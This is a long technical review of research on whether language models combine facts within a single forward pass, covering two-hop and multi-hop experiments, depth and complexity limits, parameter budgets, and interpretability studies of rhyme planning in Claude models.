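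Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all learned the single facts through fine-tuning. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write the intermediate answer, such as "Hay", first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

A model with chance-level accuracy could still give the correct city slightly more probability than other cities. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives an answer more probability. The loss on correct answers was nearly identical to the loss on answers drawn at random from the test set, so neither model showed a sign of favoring the correct city.

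GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, did no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is only a rough test of size, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o-mini when it could write out its steps, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was the cause.

The order in which a model's layers store facts does not seem to fully explain the failure. In Biran and colleagues' "hopping too late" account, a model may store the second fact in layers that come too early to be useful. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the loss barely improved. They then added a training term that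 rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 of 32. The model learned to do this for the chains in its training data but not for new ones.

Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document. A model could do this without combining the facts, because reading "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." can teach it to predict "Showing" after "Russ". Llama also had some success when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains. There it can read the facts in the prompt instead of retrieving them from its parameters.

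### One invented fact and one natural fact

The 2024 paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. A later revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, calls models "undeniably capable" of doing so. The change is based on an added experiment, run only on Llama 3 8B, in which one of the two facts was real.

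The researchers made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favorite language, which requires combining the invented fact with a natural one that the model could know from pretraining, who created Scala. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. If every correct answer relied on a natural fact that the model could also state on its own, it combined about 31% of the pairs it knew, a compositionality gap of about 69%.

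So the original conclusion was too strong, but models are still unreliable at combining separately learned facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the half-invented test on Llama 3 8B and got 17%. Shi counted this as a case of the two-hop curse, although Balesni and colleagues had treated almost the same score as a success. The 17% is well above the near-zero result for two invented facts, but well below the 67% that the model scored in Shi's test when the question named the real thing directly.

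Shi traced the weakness to the way fine-tuning stores a fact. Most of the tests changed a fact about someone the model already knew. For example, Shi taught Qwen2.5-7B that a person was now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, the model answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 54% when the same questions depended on the original facts. Many of its wrong answers were just "Japan".

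To find out why, Shi tested whether learning the new fact made the model's activations at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" this person similar to its activations at "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In the layer where the model finishes using the phrase, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, up from 23% before fine-tuning. When Shi replaced it with the activation for "Japan", accuracy on one form of the questions rose from below 30% to about 55%. The model could therefore do the second lookup if it had a usable representation of Japan, but fine-tuning had taught it to output the word without forming that representation where it was needed for the second lookup.

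Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar, that a representation good for outputting "Hay" may be a poor starting point for looking up facts about Hay. They admitted that this doesn't explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. The model's earlier exposure to the bridge may be part of the reason. Hay occurs in only two facts, whereas Scala occurs in a great many texts, and pretraining may have taught the model to use Scala as a starting point for other facts.

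In Shi's small comparison of model sizes, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 38% accurate after fine-tuning and 61% accurate with the original facts. Both figures are seven or eight points higher than the 7-billion model's, so size helped, but the gap between fine-tuned and original facts hardly changed. Changing the training method helped much more. The 7-billion model reached 71% when Shi added a training term that pulled the phrase's activation toward that of the new entity.

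### A hundred thousand invented people

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that has already learned how to store and use them. A model might combine invented facts better if it were trained on them from the start. Karmim and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI design from 2019, from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, including a birthday, a birth city and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy.

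They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping friends and enemies in the same group. For the first group, most versions of the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birth city of a person's friend. The second group appeared only in biographies. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

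They tried nine formats for the extra text. Some used ordinary sentences and others used labeled triples, which express a fact as an entity, a relation and a value. Only some named the friend. The table gives accuracy for the baseline and five of the formats.

| Extra text about the exposed group | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two-hop | Unexposed, single facts | Unexposed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
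| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, friend unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, friend named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Triples, friend unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Triples, friend named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| All four of these | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for the unexposed group stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine formats. Some formats left so little room for the biographies that the model also lost many single facts about these people. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because when Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the model answered both single facts correctly, its success rate for unexposed people was still zero.

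The 76% for exposed people may come mostly from memory rather than composition. The formats that worked by themselves leave out the friend's name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," which already answers the two-hop question. The researchers separated practice people from test people in the questions but not in the pretraining text, so the model could have read the answer for a test person there and repeated it.

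The formats that name the friend support this suspicion. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", the model can predict Ashford because it knows where Delia Crane was born, without connecting Ashford with Marcus. Used alone, these formats left two-hop accuracy at 2%.

The paper's breakdown by single facts gives a further reason for doubt. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about exposed test people, but only 60% of those for which it also got both single facts right. If the two figures come from comparable runs, the model did better when it got at least one of the single facts wrong. A model that looks up the friend and then the friend's birth city should do worse in that case.

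Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition, even for exposed people. A model that had learned a general way to follow a relation might have managed a third hop. The test is somewhat unfair, because a third hop takes more layers and, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, far more training data. But the result fits what the researchers who ran the experiment concluded, which is that the extra text created "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic".

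### The claim that scale would not help

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would fail in the same way. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters on the same amount of text. The larger models also have more layers. Single-fact accuracy for unexposed people was 93% or 94% in all three, and two-hop accuracy was 1%.

These runs are a weak test of the claim, because the two larger models were trained only on the version without any combined facts. In that version the smallest model reached just 8% even on the exposed group, so it had hardly any ability to combine facts, and little to extend to other people. A better test would train the largest model on the best mixture of formats and then ask it about the unexposed group. Even that model would have only about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 8B.

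For larger models, the researchers rely on the GPT-3 results of Press and colleagues, which cover models with up to 175 billion parameters. But those models answered many two-hop questions correctly, and nobody controlled which facts appeared together in their training data.

They also argue from principle that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". If this means that a model must be trained on combinations of a person's facts before it can combine them itself, it assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. A model that generalizes gets answers right without a training signal for each one, and the 50,000 exposed people provide plenty of examples of the rule. Whether a much larger network would extend the rule to everyone else is an empirical question.

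GPT-4o's failure is better evidence for the claim about scale. The model was fine-tuned on two-hop questions and answers for 450 chains, but it still couldn't combine the facts in the other 243. The design closely resembles the GPT-2 experiment, but with a far more capable model, fewer examples, and fine-tuning instead of pretraining. The claim is therefore plausible, but the runs up to 774 million parameters do little to establish it.

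### Upper layers that only finish answers

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of why exposure matters so much. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts made of meaningless symbols, a setup from *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang and colleagues, 2024). Grokking is a jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), Wang and colleagues found that a transformer could answer new two-hop questions if it was trained far beyond the point where it fitted its training data. Its lower layers found the bridge entity, and its upper layers used it to retrieve the answer. But this worked only with facts that had already appeared in two-hop training examples.

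Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 facts in all. They trained the network on every fact by itself and on 273,600 two-hop questions, all built from the same 95% of the facts. We call those facts practiced and the other 5%, which never appeared in a two-hop question during training, isolated. The four kinds of test question differ in whether each lookup needs a practiced or an isolated fact.

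| First lookup | Second lookup | Standard network | Network with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | Partial, late in training | 97% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network can, at least sometimes, use an isolated fact as the first step in its reasoning, but not as the last. For example, if it has learned "Hay was born in Showing" only as a separate fact, it can't use this fact after working out that Russ's spouse is Hay.

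The lower layers produced a representation of the bridge entity by layer 5. The researchers replaced this with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Early in training, it usually didn't. Later, the swap began to work for representations from practiced facts, as accuracy rose on questions built from two practiced facts. It then began to work for representations from isolated facts, as accuracy rose on questions that started with an isolated fact. By then, the network represented an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

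The fault was in the upper layers. When the network answers a single-fact question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers have already retrieved Showing, so the upper layers only have to turn that representation into an output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear map, a single matrix multiplication, from layer 5 to the final layer. The map was almost perfect for single-fact questions and clearly worse for two-hop questions, in which the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation.

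Training on single facts therefore does not teach the upper layers to look up Hay's birthplace from a representation of Hay. Training on two-hop questions does, but only for the facts those questions use. The training data thus explains "hopping too late": the network stores the isolated fact only in layers that the bridge has already passed. To test this, the researchers trained the upper layers further on isolated facts, using internal representations as input instead of ordinary symbols. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

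### Two remedies that add no parameters

A simpler repair is to make the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so that the input passes through one set of four layers twice. Anything the network learns to look up on the first pass is then also available on the second, so it doesn't have to learn isolated facts again in the upper layers.

For this to work, the bridge entity has to enter the second pass in roughly the same form as an entity entering the first. Zhang and colleagues compared the two forms using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the network with shared weights. The repair also helped with natural-language questions based on Wikidata, where a GPT-style network reached 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66%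 when both were.

Venuto and Venuto changed only how the training data presented the facts. In the usual format, a single fact has its relation in second place, but the last relation of a two-hop question is in third place. They added a second copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to third place. With this change, a standard eight-layer transformer learned to combine isolated facts as well, eventually with complete accuracy.

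The new format worked only alongside the two-hop questions, and without them the network couldn't combine any facts at all. When the researchers instead removed the reformatted copies of the practiced facts, the network could no longer combine isolated ones. It seems that the two-hop questions taught the network how to combine facts, and that the shared format let it apply this to facts it had never practiced. The main experiment used only 200 entities and 20 relations, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

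A network can answer correctly from isolated facts without taking two steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a different change to the data, adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself. This was enough to produce correct two-hop answers in a simple setting. But according to Venuto and Venuto, the researchers who proposed it attribute the effect to a direct shortcut from the first entity to the answer. The change failed when Venuto and Venuto tried it in their own, more complex setting.

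### Why more parameters may not help

An ordinary eight-layer transformer can evidently represent the general procedure, since Venuto and Venuto's network learned it after a change in the data. Training on the original data produced a narrower procedure. Every two-hop question in that data uses practiced facts, so a network that can combine only those facts has no more training error than one that can combine any. Adding parameters doesn't change that. It may even make the narrow procedure more likely, because it leaves more room in the upper layers for second copies of the practiced facts.

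This matches the condition in the 2019 prediction that greater capacity matters only if training rewards its use. Capacity also does not track parameter count here, because training finds a more widely usable procedure in the network with shared weights, even though it has about half as many layer parameters as the standard one.

None of these networks had to search, but a search would need the same kind of reuse. The model would have to apply the same scoring step to every candidate it considers, including candidates it never scored in training. If ordinary training teaches a model to apply a step only to the facts that step was used on, a search learned the same way might work only for candidates the model had scored in training.

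Some evidence also bears on the opposite idea, that having few parameters pushes networks toward compact, general procedures. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that transformers appear to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps, but only once if they can write the steps out. Memorizing every two-hop answer separately can take even more space than learning each fact twice. With suitable data, very small models still got stuck memorizing the answers one by one, although they would have done better by composing the facts.

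## What parameters, layers and data each buy in longer reasoning chains

When models learned facts separately, changing the training data or sharing weights between layers helped them combine those facts more than adding parameters did. But two-hop questions are a poor test of what parameters, layers and data each contribute, because two lookups easily fit into a dozen layers. Longer chains are a better test. "Who is the boss of the mentor of the teacher of Jennifer?" needs three lookups in a fixed order, and each further relation adds another.

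Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people, arranged them in five tiers of 100, and linked each person to people in the next tier through 20 relations such as "teacher" and "boss". Every question started with someone in the lowest tier. They trained the models on all the individual facts and a random sample of the questions, then tested them on other questions. With so many training questions, nearly every fact must have appeared in at least one of them. The models therefore only had to find new combinations of facts they had already practiced using, which is the easiest of the four cases that Zhang and colleagues compared.

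### Ten times the data for each extra hop

With 20 relations, there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible chains of two relations, 8,000 chains of three and 160,000 chains of four. Each chain can start from any of 100 people. The table compares the number of possible questions with the smallest training set that gave the model more than 80% accuracy on questions it had not seen.

| Hops | Chains of relations | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
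|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The models improved suddenly as the data grew. Accuracy was 6% with a million four-hop questions and 100% with two million. The model trained on two million was answering questions from the seven eighths of the questions it had never seen, so it can't have memorized the answers.

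Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three chain lengths and a few training set sizes, with just one size for two hops, which is weak evidence for an exact rate. In a second dataset with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops took 5 times as many questions as two hops, and four hops took 20 times as many as two. The increase is still steep, but smaller with fewer relations to choose from.

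Each extra hop adds a lookup and multiplies the number of chains. To find out which of these makes training need so much data, the researchers restricted the first two relations in the four-hop questions to a single choice each. That left 400 chains, as many as in the two-hop task, and the model learned the four-hop task from as much data as the two-hop task needed. The amount of data required rose quickly as they allowed more relations in the first two places.

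The test is imperfect because the restricted task may take only three lookups. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two tiers up, and the model can learn that as one fact. But ordinary three-hop questions needed ten times as much data, so the number of chains still seems to be the main cause.

### Learning short chains first

Most of this data requirement depends on the order of training. Yao and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop questions. The model learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was less than an eighth of the original amount. Three-hop questions still required twice as much data as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions required five times as much as two-hop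 questions.

Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only a little, and the four-hop task still needed two million examples. Both approaches used the same number of training steps, so the improvement came from the order of the questions. The researchers also removed test questions that contained a shorter training question, because the model could have answered part of them from memory.

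The activations suggest why order matters. Without a curriculum, the layers responsible for the first three lookups began to work at about the same time, around training step 17,000. With a curriculum, the model learned the early lookups first and added later ones to them. This resembles the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised about search. A four-hop question gives the model little reward for getting the first lookup right, whereas a two-hop question rewards it much sooner. A network with the same number of parameters can therefore learn a longer procedure when the data includes shorter questions that reward the intermediate steps.

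### One lookup after another

To see how the successful four-hop model worked, Yao and colleagues trained probes to identify each intermediate person. The probes could identify all of them at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token with ones from another question in which only one intermediate person was different. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second in layers two and three, and changing the third and fourth in deeper layers, which showed that the model was working through the chain in order.

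If each lookup depends on the one before, a network with too few layers should fail on long chains. The researchers tested this on the smaller dataset, giving each network enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three-hop | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-hop | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

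To get above 90%, the models needed three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. This fits the claim that the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of hops, by about one layer per hop, although the range is again short.

Adding more layers than the chain requires did not make up for missing data. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to about 770 million parameters, still needed 5 times as much data for three hops as for two, and 20 times as much for four, just as the smallest model did. When trained on half the data needed for four hops, the three sizes scored 9%, 10% and 11%. The results for the larger models come from single runs, but they show no sign that a bigger network can learn the rule from noticeably fewer examples.

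### What one forward pass cannot do

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers. For a transformer with L layers that answers k-hop questions,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits used to store each number, d is the width of the network, and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. An attention head is the part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones.

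The proof compares the number of bits the model needs with the number its attention heads can deliver. In a question, the relations ("the boss of the mentor of the teacher of") come before the person's name, so the model has to process them without the name. Everything it works out about the relations must then reach the last four tokens through the attention heads, which can deliver at most 4LHpd bits. For some sets of relations, the number of chains the model must tell apart grows exponentially with k, and telling them apart takes at least k/2 bits. Setting 4LHpd ≥ k/2 gives the bound.

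The result holds under two conditions. First, the tokens that each head attends to must not depend on the person named in the question. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable but could not do without it. Second, the relations must be of a difficult kind, because some sets of relations allow shortcuts that need few layers.

The bound is far too weak to explain the experiment. In the smallest GPT-2 design, d is 768 and H is 12. If each number takes 16 bits, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula rules out a single layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. It also allows extra width to make up for fewer layers, since only the product of layers, width, heads and precision has to grow.

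A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can do in sequence during one forward pass, even if the layers are made wider. This follows from treating the forward pass as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest series of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce one forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A longer input or a wider layer makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

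He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use this result to limit how accurate a model can be without written steps, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. In their main example, an object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model has to name its final orientation after n rotations. The order of the rotations matters, since turning the object and then tipping it gives a different result from tipping it and then turning it. For long enough sequences, the ceiling is at most

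1/60 + 1/nᵏ

for any fixed k. A model that answers in one pass therefore ends up doing hardly better than a random guess.

The proof relies on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, an unproved conjecture in complexity theory that fixed-depth circuits, even with gates that can count, can't solve every problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can. Most results about the limits of transformers on such problems rely on it too. He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version, which covers all sufficiently long inputs. Under this assumption, width can't replace depth even if width grows as n² or n¹⁰. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of rotations would still work, but its size would grow exponentially.

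Small transformers that wrote out no steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. During training, the researchers gave the models the correct orientation after every rotation, so a lack of feedback can't explain these limits.

These models did far more than one step per layer because rotations can be combined in parallel. A network can combine eight rotations in three rounds instead of seven by combining them in pairs, then combining the four results in pairs, then combining the last two. Fact lookups are harder to combine this way. To combine "teacher of" with "boss of" before it has identified the person, a network would have to work out the teacher's boss for everyone in the dataset. This takes much more width, which may be why Yao and colleagues' model followed one hop at a time.

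The limit still allows some search within a single pass. Fixed-depth circuits can sort a list, so in principle one pass can compare many scored candidates at once. But it can't indefinitely continue a search in which each round depends on the results of the previous one. The limit applies only once the input is long enough, so it doesn't imply that any particular model must fail on a short problem.

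He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. But the models did equally badly on easier versions of the task, where the ceiling is 100%. In one of these, the order of the steps doesn't matter and counting is enough, so lack of depth can't be the reason they failed it. The small transformers also reached only 25% accuracy at 128 steps on one of the easier versions. A fixed-depth solution exists, but training did not find it.

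### Whether deep models use their depth

If long chains of lookups helped models predict ordinary text, we might expect deeper models to use their extra layers for additional steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed math problems and measured how much the computation in later layers changed.

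Layers in the first half often affected what later layers did. Layers in the second half mattered for the next token, but skipping them had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens. When the researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction, the predictions began to resemble the final output at about the middle of the network. They concluded that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and doesn't compute results that the model will reuse.

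This could help explain why LLaMA 3 70B often failed at the second lookup in Biran and colleagues' tests, even though it had already identified the bridge entity a third of the way through its layers. If the last 40 layers mainly refine the output, far fewer layers are left for the lookups.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that questions with more hops, or harder math problems, made the model rely on deeper layers. In individual arithmetic examples, the 8-billion-parameter model used the numbers needed for later steps no deeper in the network than those needed for earlier steps. The two-hop examples were less clear, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

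Their last comparison tested what extra layers do. They took two independently trained Qwen models of different depths and measured how well a linear map could predict the activations in each layer of the deeper model from those in each layer of the shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway point in both, so the deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If it had done everything the shallower model did and then gone further, the shallower model's final layers should have resembled layers partway through the deeper one.

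These findings count against the idea that extra layers automatically lead to longer internal procedures, but they have gaps. Most of the experiments used only ten math problems, and a linear map can predict most of an activation while missing a small part that carries an intermediate result. Across 132 open base models, deeper ones also generally scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of scale. The models they examined date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's three-hop questions suggests that some newer models do more within a forward pass, though nobody outside Google can inspect its layers.

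Yao and colleagues' small network shows that a transformer can learn to use separate layers for each hop when trained on two million multi-hop questions. Web text may contain few passages in which predicting the next word depends on a long chain of unstated steps. Extra layers would then allow a longer procedure, but training would rarely reward one, which is the situation Hubinger and colleagues describe in their proviso about incentives.

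### Models larger than their data requires

Extra parameters can even make reasoning worse if training goes on long enough. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on graphs of facts, increasing width and the number of layers together. They held out some facts that followed from the others by a rule. For example, if A is a neighbor of B and B is located in C, then A is located in C. To complete a held-out fact, the model had to choose the missing item from ten options. Unlike Yao and colleagues' questions, these don't spell out the chain, so the model needs to have learned which combinations of relations imply the one in the question.

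On a real graph of 14,505 entities and about 310,000 facts, larger models always fitted the training facts better, but their loss on the missing facts first fell with size and then rose. The pattern appeared whether the researchers wrote the facts as sentences or as strings of random ID numbers. It was clearer with the numbers, which remove any hints in the names.

Oversized models could still match the best reasoning result if the researchers used a version saved before the model began to overfit, because the loss rose only with prolonged training. Wang and colleagues define the optimal size as that of the smallest model that reaches this result, beyond which a larger model brings no improvement.

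They found that the optimal size depends on a property of the data that they call graph search entropy:

H(G) = N × (log λ + R)

Here N is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. Log λ measures how unpredictable the next entity is on a random walk through the graph, and R measures how unpredictable the type of relation is. In the synthetic graphs, each additional bit of H(G) required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The relationship was strong but not exact (R² = 0.85), and it also predicted the best model size for the real graph fairly well. "Search" refers to the random walk, not to the trained model considering several routes. The researchers did not examine how the model found its answers.

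The rise in loss for large models fits one half of the 2019 argument that a lack of space pushes small networks toward compact, general procedures. With spare capacity and enough training, a model can keep improving on the facts it has seen while getting worse at inferring new ones. Memorization is a natural explanation, though only examining the activations could confirm it.

The other half of the prediction has less support, because the smallest models did not reason best. They had to compress the most, but models below a certain size could not reach the best result. The optimal size also grew with the number of entities and relation types but hardly changed with the number of rules. This suggests that most of the parameters go into representing the graph and only a few into the rules. A model must apparently be large enough to hold the facts before a compact rule helps much, and a larger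 model can find the rule just as well if training stops early enough.

### A two-hop question in seven sentences

Experiments on synthetic graphs don't show whether the same factors matter in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 pretraining runs on filtered web text, with models of 1.3 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen runs used transformers, and the other 48 used linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at it.

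In one test, the prompt contains every fact the model needs, so it doesn't have to remember anything from training. Three sentences give three people's birth years. Three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of these other people. A model that picks one of the three years at random will be right 33.3% of the time.

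Without any other text in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, which is what a model would get if it followed the link on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Every other type and size of model scored within five points of guessing. Mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter transformers' advantage.

The models easily found single facts. When the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, among five such statements, they were almost always right, and the transformers still scored at least 99.5% with 500 tokens of background. They generally failed when they had to link two people. Size seems to have helped a little, since the only models above chance were among the largest, but these had more layers as well as more parameters (32 layers, compared with 24 in the smallest).

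Allen-Zhu's models are base models, tested straight after pretraining, without the later training in following instructions and reasoning that developers give to the models people use. The models in Detkov and colleagues' 2026 study combined every pair of facts that the prompt supplied, so the failure is not a general limit on language models. Those models differ from Allen-Zhu's in size, data and later training, and we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

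Allen-Zhu doubts that a short period of training at the end can supply the missing skill. In his earlier work, a model pretrained only on error-free math solutions did not learn to correct mistakes through fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. He therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. He did not test this in the 64 runs, but his synthetic experiments support it. In those experiments, a slightly modified transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters reached near-perfect accuracy on multi-hop lookups in its prompt after training on data that contained such lookups throughout.

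## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A question about someone's birthplace has one right answer, so a model gains little by representing alternatives. But the second line of a rhyming couplet can end in any word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense, as long as the words before it lead there. A language model could write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write toward it.

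Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers, who work at Anthropic and could examine the model's activations, found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that fit the rhyme and the topic only when it reached the end of the line.

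### Features and attribution graphs

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around this called a transcoder, a wider substitute for an MLP that is trained to give nearly the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers call the transcoder's units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme.

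Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes this method in full. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature drives each later one and discard the connections that contribute little to the output. The remaining features and connections form an attribution graph.

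For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so a model can combine two facts and use a shortcut in the same answer.

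A replacement model leaves out part of the original computation. The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as an error term. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this preserves the original outputs, but nobody can interpret the error terms. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention heads either. The graph keeps fixed which earlier tokens each head read in the original run, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head read from a particular token.

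An attribution graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Two rhymes at the line break

In the graph for the carrot poem, the last word of the first line, "it", activates features for words that end in sounds like "eet", "it" and "et". At the line break, these activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features then promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Other features favor words with an "ab" sound, which also matches "grab".

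Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have produced the rhyme without planning it, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature.

To check that the model uses these features, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break. The model then wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and activating a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token after another. This affected the final word only when done at the line break. If the feature just made the model more likely to write "green" as its next word, it should have had more effect near the end of the line.

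They then activated the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 of 50 attempts. The true rate may be slightly lower, since one of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". This experiment shows that the model will usually follow a plan placed at the line break, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes such a plan itself.

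The planned word also affected the words before it, which counts as backward planning. In the researchers' graph for the word "like" in the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit".

Some of the changes are weaker evidence than others that the model prepares the line's ending. With "rabbit" injected, one poem about boxes of books gained pages that "hop and bounce". A rabbit feature might bring in such words merely because they go with rabbits, without preparing the ending. The phrase "like a" is more convincing, since it creates a place for a noun. A stricter test is to keep the altered words, remove the intervention, and see whether the line still ends in the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did this with Qwen-3 models and found no strong backward planning.

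### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later work at Anthropic used a method without transcoders and found a similar effect in a newer model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each layer, the lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Shifting the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand text samples so the direction reflects the token in general rather than its role in one sentence.

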